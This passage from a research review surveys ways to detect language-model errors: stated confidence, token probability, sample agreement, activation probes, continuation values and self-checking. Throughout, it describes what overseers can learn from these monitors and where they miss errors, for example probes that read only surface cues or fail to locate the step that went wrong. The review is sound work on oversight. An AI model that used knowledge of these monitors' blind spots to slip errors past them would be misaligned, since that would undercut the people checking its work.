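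A positive gap means that confidence predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. The average gap was +0.16 over 46 comparisons covering eight models. For the four reasoning models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 comparisons.

The gap alone doesn't show that confidence contains anything more than an imperfect estimate of correctness. A model might withhold every answer it rates below 70%. Its confidence would then perfectly predict whether it answers, however well or badly that confidence tracked the truth, and the gap would still be large.

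To rule this out, Kumaran used a second signal, the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted for calibration. In the non-reasoning models, this probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80 against 0.53–0.65 for confidence on a verbal scale. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that this probability explained and tested what was left. The remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither.

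This is good evidence for the non-reasoning models. It is weaker for the reasoning models, because the probability of the answer predicts correctness less well for them. In four of seven comparisons, that probability did worse than stated confidence, so removing its contribution may not remove all the evidence about correctness.

Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, and for the reasoning models the difference ranged from about 5 to 26 percentage points. So confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers, but largely to the extent that the model is inclined to withhold them. A model that makes a multiplication error and doesn't detect it in its trace may still be ready to give the wrong answer.

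### Half-remembered facts

Confidence also depends on how a model got its answer. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared models whose abilities had been limited in different ways. Some were smaller, some had partly degraded memories, some had their reasoning cut short, and others worked from evidence in the prompt. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in how overconfident they were. Partial or outdated memory produced much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence.

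For the hafnium question, this suggests that the riskiest model is one that has learned enough to recognise the metal and produce a plausible number such as 74, rather than one that has never come across it. That fits Anthropic's account of made-up answers, in which a familiar name switches off the model's tendency to decline.

The study is evidence against using confidence to tell knowledge errors from reasoning errors. If low confidence reliably meant missing knowledge, a damaged memory should make models less confident, but it often made them more confident. The study does not directly compare the two kinds of error, though, because reasoning from evidence can be right or wrong.

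### Token probability and sample agreement

Besides stated confidence, an overseer can use token probability (the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer) or sample agreement, which requires asking the same question several times. Reasoning affects these two measures in opposite ways.

Token probability gets worse because the model produces its answer after reading its own trace. Without reasoning, the measure is

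P(answer | question)

and with reasoning it becomes

P(answer | question, trace)

Once the trace contains "5 + 2 + 8 + 4 = 19", the model will give the answer 19 a probability close to 1. That probability shows that the answer agrees with the trace, but not that the trace is right.

Welch and colleagues tested this in models that handle both images and text. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures. A score of 1 means the measure ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and 0 means it does no better than a random order. The last column is for a separate version of the model that Qwen's developers trained to reason.

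| Measure | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten attempts | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% to 80% across the columns, so token probability became useless just as the answers got better.

To check the cause, the researchers took traces from a different set of questions about images, blanked out every mention of the final answer, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The score for token probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, nearly the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Blanking out an equal number of random words raised it only to 0.21. The length of the trace doesn't explain the effect, because longer traces went with lower confidence. The results were less clear for maths,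 where blanking out random words did a lot of damage, perhaps because it broke up the working.

Sample agreement probably improves because each attempt has its own trace. Correct reasoning leads to the same answer each time, while random slips lead to different ones. Ten attempts at the hafnium question might produce 18 seven times, and 19, 16 and 27 once each. In Goloburda and colleagues' tests of non-reasoning models, by contrast, agreement did somewhat worse than token probability. Reasoning doesn't always help. In naming the breed of a cat or dog in a photograph, which requires little reasoning, the score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26 with prompted reasoning. Measuring agreement across ten attempts also takes about ten times as much computation as making one.

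The main weakness of agreement, as with Nan and colleagues' method, is that it misses errors that every attempt repeats. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors into four types by which measures could catch them.

| | Attempts disagree | Attempts agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: agreement gives a warning | Entrenched: neither measure gives a warning |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: both give a warning | Knotted: token probability gives a warning |

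Catching entrenched errors requires an outside check, such as a second model with different training. This check can fail if both models learned the same misconception. Chauhan gave Llama 3 8B 500 questions that have no answer, and it made up an answer in 93% of cases. The entrenched group contained 62% of all its responses. Agreement, token probability and judgements by other models did little better than chance at picking out the bad responses, with AUROCs of at most 0.59.

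The four types describe how an error looks from outside, so they don't identify its cause. A model that doesn't know hafnium's atomic number may guess a different one each time, while a model that follows a wrong rule, such as doubling instead of squaring, will repeat its error in every attempt. Scattered answers therefore don't always mean shaky reasoning, and repeated ones don't always mean the model has learned a false fact. Chauhan puts memorised misconceptions and repeated reasoning failures in the same entrenched group. The experiments cover only short factual questions, so they don't show how often reasoning errors repeat.

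### Uncertainty measured along a trace

Token probability at the end of a trace is misleading because the model has already settled on its answer. Its uncertainty while it is still reasoning may be more informative. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain five small models were at each point in a trace, both about the next word and about the eventual answer. They summarised each series of measurements by its average level early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then used these features in a simple statistical model to predict whether the final answer was right.

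On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 depending on the model. Uncertainty fell during most reasoning traces, but it fell more steeply and less evenly in correct ones. For one model, AUROC reached 0.80 using only the first 300 tokens, so an overseer could in principle stop a bad attempt early and start again.

Results were much weaker on ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems. AUROC was 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.52–0.67 for the other four models. ProntoQA is in one respect a cleaner test of reasoning than GSM8K, because its problems include the premises needed to solve them. The method also needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong for each model and type of problem. It predicts whether the whole trace will succeed but doesn't identify the step where a trace went wrong.

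### Training for calibrated confidence

Several groups have tried to improve stated confidence. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had a model attempt each school maths problem ten times, used its success rate as the confidence label, and trained it to state that label after its answer, without correcting its reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, ECE on new GSM8K problems fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. On harder MATH-500 problems, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.63.

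Every attempt at a question gets the same label, so this training teaches the model how hard a question is, not whether it has just made a mistake. Knowing the difficulty can be enough for an AUROC of 0.81, as the example of easy and hard questions showed. But the training did change how the model reasoned. It wrote longer answers when its confidence was low, and it checked some of its own work in 20% of its answers, compared with under 1.5% before.

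Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded confidence according to whether the particular answer was right. With stated confidence p, the model earned

2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one

An answer given with full confidence scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while an answer given with zero confidence scores 0 either way. As with *CALIBER*, the best policy is to state the true probability of being right.

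On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of errors with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Accuracy hardly changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, so the model made almost as many errors but rarely stated high confidence in them. Guo and colleagues call errors with confidence above 50% "epistemic" and the rest "aleatoric". These labels describe how confident the model was, so the drop in "epistemic" errors doesn't mean that it knew more facts.

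They also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker while it was still reasoning. The rewards were as follows:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the model has a probability a of being right, its expected score is 3.5a with the marker and 5a − 2(1 − a) without it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when a is below 4/7, or about 57%. Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain may come from better formatting. The share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

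The marker comes closer than a final percentage to identifying the source of the model's doubt, because the prompt tells the model to use it when it is uncertain "about a fact". But the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A model that knew hafnium's number but doubted its own multiplication would gain as much from writing the marker as one that doubted the number, so training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing the two kinds of doubt.

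### What an overseer can infer from high confidence

How much a high confidence means depends on how often the model states it when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states at least 90% confidence for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The probability that a highly confident answer is right is

(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.85) ≈ 0.63

The overseer learns almost nothing from high confidence, since 60% of all the answers were right anyway. Lower confidence is rarer and more informative. By the same calculation, only a third of those answers are right, so they are worth checking.

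High confidence is better evidence that an answer is right if training has made it rare among wrong answers, as Guo and colleagues' training did, and it is still common among right ones. But the overseer needs evidence of this from questions similar to the one the model is answering. After *CALIBER*'s training on maths, the 7-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on new maths problems and 0.30 on SimpleQA, where it got only 5% of the answers right. Good calibration on maths is therefore little reason to trust the same model's confidence about obscure facts.

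When there is no such record, Kumaran's results suggest treating high confidence mainly as a sign that the model will keep its answer. The model may keep it whether it got 22 from a wrong atomic number or 19 from a wrong square.

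## What a model's internal activity reveals about each kind of uncertainty

The confidence a model states in its text can be high whether its reasoning was right or wrong. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. Activations may help them detect errors that stated confidence doesn't reveal. If missing knowledge and faulty reasoning affect activations differently, researchers could also use them to help identify which one caused an error.

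### How to train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer will be correct, from a model's activations. At each position in the text, a layer's activations form a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A linear probe uses a direction in that space that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found such a direction with a simple method called difference of means:

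1. Ask the model many questions, and record its activations at the end of each question, before it starts to answer.
2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Average the activations for the questions it got right (μ_right) and for those it got wrong (μ_wrong).
4. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction w.

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

To score a new question with activations h, the probe measures how far h lies along this direction from μ, the midpoint between the two averages:

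score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means h is closer to the average for right answers. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activations (3.5, 2) scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.4, so the probe predicts a right answer.

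A probe's training labels record only whether each answer was right, so the probe may pick up anything that tends to go with right answers, such as an easy topic. Even if the probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe has found. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

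Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, ran this kind of test on knowledge uncertainty. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they then calculated

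separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They scored each feature on the type of entity where it did worst and chose the one with the highest score, so the feature had to work for songs as well as players. They found a feature for unknown entities in the same way, with the two shares swapped. In Gemma 2 2B, "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine" activate the known-entity feature, while "Turquoise Submarine" and a made-up player called Wilson Brown activate the unknown-entity feature.

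Steering these features changed whether the model answered. When the researchers added the unknown-entity feature to the activations of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Adding the known-entity feature led it to invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature also seems to interfere with recall by reducing how much later parts of the network draw on the name.

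Anthropic describes a similar mechanism for made-up answers in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name switches off the model's tendency to decline to answer. The commentary *On the puzzling behavior of generative AIs* (2025) discusses this study.

These features are good evidence that models represent something about their own knowledge. But the features respond to a name, and a model can recognise "hafnium" without knowing its atomic number. Ferrando and colleagues warn that this kind of awareness may be specific to factual recall, so the features are not evidence that models also represent doubts about their reasoning.

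### Predicting success from the question alone

A probe for correctness could in principle cover both kinds of uncertainty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained such probes on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on other subjects. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. The middle column shows results for the model's stated confidence, and the last shows results for a classifier that uses only the question's text, encoded by a separate model.

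| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe did best on all four sets of factual questions but was no better than guessing on GSM8K. For the other five models, its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.53–0.60.

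The paper suggests that models may represent factual correctness and arithmetic correctness separately. The result for simple arithmetic doesn't fit this division neatly, unless a model answers "What is 5 plus 2?" largely by recall. A division between recalling an answer and working one out over several steps would fit better. Even so, different directions for different tasks are weak evidence of different kinds of uncertainty. When the researchers trained probes on each of the smaller datasets, most of the directions were nearly unrelated, even though several of the datasets were purely factual. Some probes had probably learned cues specific to their dataset.

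The trivia direction may measure familiarity more than correctness. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" tended to score even lower than those it attempted and got wrong. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. As with a familiar metal given the wrong atomic number, the subject was well known but the number was wrong, and the probe didn't detect the error.

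### Reading a solution as the model writes it

A probe can also read activations while the model is writing. In Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, the aim was to catch made-up names, dates and citations as they appear. The researchers had models write long factual answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each of these details as supported or not. They trained a probe to give every token i a probability of belonging to a fabricated detail:

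p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A detail's score is the highest p_i among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which requires the model to answer the same question several times, reached 0.71. The labels were imperfect, since in a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

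The probes also worked on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, although they were trained only on factual text. The researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.86 and the version that changed the model had 0.88, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of about 0.85.

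### Why the two probes differ on maths

Both probes were trained on factual questions and read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, but on mathematics the probe from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored 0.50 and the one from Obeso and colleagues scored 0.86. The gap may come from when each probe reads the activations. The first reads them at the end of the question, before the model has made any mistake. If a model usually squares 72 correctly, its activations at that point may not show that this time it will write 5284 instead of 5184. The second probe reads the activations at every token of the solution, including the wrong one.

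*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this better because it compares different positions in the same traces. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait" or "alternatively", and then try again. The researchers split traces at such words, had another model mark each intermediate answer right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict the marks from the reasoning model's activations. For one model on MATH, the probe was 79% accurate when it used the activations at the answer. Its accuracy was about 10 points lower halfway between one answer and the next, and about 14 points lower a tenth of the way. Probing later helps, but much of the information is present well before the answer.

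Timing can't be the whole explanation, because some probes predict success in mathematics from the question alone. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites a probe that predicts which competition problems a reasoning model will solve before the trace begins. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also got decent results on GSM8K when they trained a probe on GSM8K itself. The activations therefore contained some information about success on word problems, but the direction learned from trivia did not capture it.

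The two experiments also used different mathematics problems and different kinds of training text. Taking the highest-scoring token tends to give long solutions higher scores, because they contain more tokens. If long solutions are wrong more often, as they were in the tests of response length, that alone would raise the AUROC. A fairer comparison would train one probe at the end of the question and another along the solution, using the same problems and training text for both.

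### How well correctness probes transfer

Zhang and colleagues tested how well their probes transfer from one type of reasoning to another. The table gives AUROCs for intermediate answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, and KnowLogic is a set of logic questions.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
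| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The GSM8K and MATH probes each worked well on the other's dataset but poorly on logic. The logic probe ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but its probabilities were far off, with an expected calibration error of 0.17–0.31 on mathematics compared with 0.07 on logic. It could help an overseer decide which mathematics answers to check first, but not estimate how likely each one is to be correct.

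The researchers also used a probe to stop a model's reasoning once an intermediate answer looked right, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. The model had evidently kept reasoning after its activations indicated that an answer was probably correct, so it wasn't making full use of that information.

A version of difference of means also works on whole traces. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracted a model's activations at the start of its reasoning from those at the end, leaving mostly the change made by reasoning. It averaged this change separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect traces, then classified new traces by which average was closer. On AIME 2024 problems, the method was 81% accurate for traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while GPT-4o was 59% accurate when it judged the final response and 48% when it read the whole trace. The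 method was also 81% accurate for a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, but it classified about half of the wrong solutions as correct.

### Errors in addition

A model may fail a competition problem because it can't recall a theorem or because it makes a reasoning mistake, so probes that predict these failures don't isolate reasoning uncertainty. Addition isolates reasoning better because the question supplies both numbers. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. They trained one probe to predict the first digit of the model's upcoming answer and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the later layers, both probes were right more than 90% of the time, even though the model got half of the test sums wrong.

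A probe might find the true digit by doing the addition itself. The researchers checked this at an early layer, where other probes could already read nearly all the digits of the two numbers. Probes could not yet read the true sum there, so the original probe was probably relying on something the model worked out later. The researchers cautiously conclude that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model doesn't always turn into the right output.

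When the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Detectors of this kind were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They were still more than 80% accurate on school word problems, where the model wrote each step as a sum. When the model redid the steps that a detector flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and made none of the correct ones wrong.

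This comes close to detecting, attributing and localising an error at once, since the detector flags a particular sum, where only the addition can go wrong. But it works because the researchers already knew where to look and for what kind of mistake. It also checks only the first digit, so it would miss 5284 in place of 5184.

### Computing a sum and checking it

Models often fail to detect a wrong sum, even though their activations may contain the right one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They showed each model a short solution to a problem about adding two single-digit numbers and asked whether it was valid. The solution stated the sum twice, for example "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and an error could appear in either place or both.

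The models mostly checked whether the two numbers matched. The researchers traced this check to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. When only one number was wrong, Qwen2.5 1.5B judged about 60% of cases correctly, and the other three models 86–99%. When both numbers were wrong but matched, Qwen's accuracy was only 12%, and the others also had great difficulty. Yet all four models could give the right sum every time they were asked for it.

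The models checked for errors in their middle layers but finished computing the sum only in higher layers, so the correct answer came too late for the check. In a test of this explanation, adding Qwen's layer 22 activations at layer 1 raised its accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the others.

In the hafnium trace that ends in 19, the model uses the wrong square in its next line, and everything afterwards agrees with it, so a check for matching numbers would miss the error. The models in this study are tiny, though, and larger ones may check their work differently, especially if they write the check out.

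Circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a task, can match a model's correct answers without reproducing most of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for choosing which of two names completes a sentence. In one setting, the circuits matched GPT-2 small on at least 97% of the prompts it got right but reproduced only 11–42% of its errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues likewise identified their circuits from cases that the models judged correctly, so the experiment with layer 22 is better evidence of why the checks fail than the circuits are.

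### Whether a wrong trace could have been saved

Addition is a very simple form of reasoning. The most detailed test of probes on long reasoning is the October 2026 study by Subhnil and colleagues. They had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each attempt nearly 36,000 hard mathematics problems, most of them four times, to test whether probes could tell different kinds of failure apart and find the step that caused a failure.

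They defined these failures using continuation value, the probability that a model, continuing from a given point in its reasoning, reaches a correct answer. They estimated it by having the model continue several times, usually eight, and counting how often it succeeded. A low value doesn't always mean that a trace is lost, because the model may correct itself later. The researchers therefore took the best value at the current step or any later one:

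V*_t = the largest of V_t, V_{t+1}, …, V_T

They called a trace unrecoverable from the first step t at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. This gives three kinds of wrong trace:

- **Capability gap:** the trace is unrecoverable from the start, before the model has written anything.
- **Ruined trace:** the trace is recoverable at first, but becomes unrecoverable at a particular step.
- **Near miss:** the trace remains recoverable to the end, although its final answer is wrong.

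In the example below, each number is the share of eight continuations that succeed.

| Before step 1 | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capability gap |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | Ruined at step 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Near miss |

In the middle row, every continuation from step 1 fails, but some from step 2 succeed. The trace was therefore still recoverable after step 1, and step 3 made it unrecoverable.

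The hafnium question shows that missing knowledge and faulty reasoning can each cause either a "capability gap" or a "ruined trace", so we can't infer the cause from the kind of failure.

| Cause | Capability gap | Ruined trace |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model always recalls 74 | The model recalls 72 in half its attempts, but 74 in this one |
| Faulty reasoning | The model always doubles instead of squaring | The model usually squares correctly, but writes 5284 in this trace |

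A capability gap shows only that almost none of the continuations succeeded. The model may lack a theorem, or it may know every theorem it needs and never find the right way to combine them. The researchers also limited each continuation to 4,096 tokens, so some may have been cut off before reaching an answer. Errors in the reference marking made some correct answers look like failures.

### Which failures a confidence probe misses

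The researchers trained a "confidence probe" to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe read two layers at each step of the trace. At the final step its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, and it was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of no more than 0.024. The researchers counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Kind of wrong trace | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
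|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined trace | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

A well-calibrated probe can miss this many errors because errors are uncommon. The 8B model got about 83% of its traces right, so a calibrated probe should rate most traces above 50%. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also flag more correct traces.

The difference between ruined traces and near misses doesn't depend on the cutoff. For a randomly chosen ruined trace and near miss from the 8B model, the probe gives the ruined trace the higher score 76% of the time. After the researchers controlled for trace length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start, the probe still missed ruined traces 12.5 percentage points more often than near misses. For the 4B model the difference was only 3.7 points, below the 8 points the researchers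 had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. One possible reason for the difference is that a model has committed to its wrong answer by the end of a ruined trace but not by the end of a near miss. That would fit Kumaran's finding that stated confidence follows commitment more than correctness.

A different probe on the same layers, trained to predict estimated continuation values for wrong traces instead of a plain "wrong", reversed the order. It scored the ruined trace higher only 40% of the time for the 8B model and 36% for the 4B model. This is roughly what its training should produce, since a near miss ends with a higher continuation value than a ruined trace. The two probes also differed in how they weighted the steps and in whether they could look ahead in the trace, so the targets may not account for the whole reversal. Still, an overseer needs to know how a probe was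 trained to infer the kind of failure from a low score.

Separating capability gaps from ruined traces was harder. The confidence probe missed both about equally often. A classifier that read a sparse version of the activations from one finished wrong trace per problem reached an AUROC of 0.72 for the 8B model and 0.67 for the 4B model, compared with 0.67 and 0.62 for the best method without access to activations. The classifier is useful only once someone knows that the answer is wrong, and even a perfect one would not show whether the model lacked a fact.

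### Finding the step that ruined the trace

Ruined traces usually fail late, about three-quarters of the way through for the 8B model. The researchers therefore compared their probes with a rule that looks only at length. For a trace with L steps, it guesses

step = f × (L − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number

where f is a fraction chosen from other traces. A guess counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the right one.

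For the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step scored a hit on 46.3% of 2,289 ruined traces, against 46.9% for the length rule. It did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging the predictions of five runs beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training set-ups. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates continuation values, and it scored 43% against 50% for the rule.

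The activations may still contain information about the step's location. Because of an alignment error, the probes often read activations from slightly too early in the text, and for about half of the traces the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier step. Estimates from 4 to 16 continuations are also noisy, so some of the target steps were probably misidentified. The averaged probes' small advantage suggests that they picked up something besides length.

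Running more continuations works better than either method. A search that first tested every second step and then narrowed the range came within two steps of the target in 80% of ruined traces. That figure somewhat overstates the search's accuracy, because the search used the same estimates that had defined the target. The search also needs the correct answer in advance to tell which continuations succeed, so developers can use it only on questions with known answers, such as those in a test set. Process reward models, which score each step, don't need the answer when in use.

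### Whether probes read only surface cues

Wrong solutions often look different from right ones. For example, they may be longer or contain more backtracking. A probe that detects only these differences adds nothing to what a reader could learn from the text.

Subhnil and colleagues tested this with a classifier that used 11 features of the written trace, including the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, against 0.81 for the confidence probe. The researchers had decided beforehand to credit a probe with using internal information only if it beat the classifier by at least 0.05, and the confidence probe did not. They also cite research in which adding a few typical words to ordinary text activated 45–90% of the features that seemed to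 mark reasoning.

Obeso and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on one model could detect fabricated details in another model's answers almost as well as in its own model's, usually with an AUROC only 0.02–0.04 lower. The probe had no access to the internal activity that produced the other model's answers, so it must have relied on the text and on its own model's knowledge of the subject.

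But the probes seem to use more than surface cues. Adding the confidence probe's score to the 11 text features raised their AUROC by 0.03–0.04. After the researchers removed the influence of length, difficulty and three other variables, the probe still reached 0.72–0.73. Gemma's activations also revealed the true sum when its written answer was wrong, which a sentence count could not do. On new factual subjects, the trivia-trained probe did much better than a classifier that used only the text of the question.

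The evidence that activations carry information beyond the text is therefore stronger for factual recall and simple sums than for long reasoning. The evidence that models use this information is weaker still. Steering with the known-entity and unknown-entity features changes a model's behavior, but Subhnil and colleagues cite a study in which steering along a correctness direction did not consistently make two models more accurate.

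### Using probes to monitor a model

A probe needs access to activations, so outside users of a commercial model depend on its developer to run one. For the developer, a linear probe takes far less compute than measuring agreement between samples, because the model computes the activations anyway.

The share of warnings that are false alarms depends on how common errors are. Obeso and colleagues' best probe caught about 70% of fabricated details while also flagging 10% of real ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 names and dates, of which 50 are fabricated. The probe would flag 35 of those and 95 of the 950 real ones, so only 27% of its warnings would be right. That may be good enough for choosing which details to look up, but not for deleting them automatically. When the researchers made Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer whenever the probe scored a token too high, its remaining answers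 were more reliable. But reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of its correct answers, and the researchers judged the method not yet ready for practical use.

How to respond to a warning depends on the probe. An active unknown-entity feature is a reason to look something up, and a warning at an equals sign is a reason to redo the arithmetic. A low score from a general correctness probe justifies a check but doesn't show what to check. A high score is weak evidence that the answer is right when the model knows a subject well but has one fact wrong, or when the 8B Qwen model has followed a flawed reasoning trace to its end.

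A developer could run a knowledge probe and an arithmetic probe side by side and attribute each error to missing knowledge or faulty arithmetic, depending on which probe responds. To test this, the developer would need to try both probes on wrong answers with known causes, such as those the model corrected once it was given a fact or the working. None of these experiments used such answers, so a response from the knowledge probe could just mean that the question was hard.

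## Whether models catch mistakes by checking their own work

In self-verification, a model checks its own answer or reasoning without outside feedback. Unlike a probe, this doesn't require access to the model's activations or a set of marked answers to learn from. It can help if the check goes wrong in different places from the first attempt, but not if the model repeats the same mistake.

### What a second look can add

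Suppose a model's answers are right with probability 0.82, the figure for a trace of 20 independent steps that are each 99% reliable. The model then checks every answer. The check catches 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 820 | 180 | 82% |
| Passed | 779 | 36 | 96% |
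| Rejected | 41 | 144 | 22% |

The probability that an answer is right, given that it passed, is

(0.82 × 0.95) / (0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.20) ≈ 0.96

The check raises the probability that an accepted answer is right because right answers pass more often than wrong ones, 95% of the time against 20%. If the check repeats the original mistake, wrong answers pass as often as right ones, and the probability stays at 0.82. For example, a model that mistakenly started from 74 and got 22 can square 74 again, add the digits and approve the same answer.

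The same problem limits repeated checks. If a second check missed errors independently of the first, 99% of the answers that passed both would be right. But if the model never catches the 36 missed errors, a second check only rejects more right answers, and the share of passing answers that are right stays at about 95%.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, measured these rates on 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems that people had already graded. When GPT-5 mini read each solution once, it accepted 92% of the right ones, and its overall score implies that it caught about 66% of the wrong ones. The researchers then had it read the whole solution, then each half, then smaller parts, and reject the solution as soon as it found a flaw. This way, it accepted 85% of the right solutions and caught 82% of the wrong ones. At these rates,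 passing the check would raise the example's 0.82 to 0.92 after the single reading and 0.95 after the closer one. However, the model was judging solutions from a benchmark, so there was no special reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as the writer.

Strong and weak models accepted similar shares of the correct solutions and differed mainly in how many errors they caught. Huang and colleagues therefore reject a solution if any reading finds a flaw, instead of taking a majority vote. If one reading had a 40% chance of catching a subtle error, at least one of five independent readings would catch it 92% of the time, but a majority would do so only 32% of the time. The drawback is that a false-alarm rate of 5% per reading would grow to 23% across five readings.

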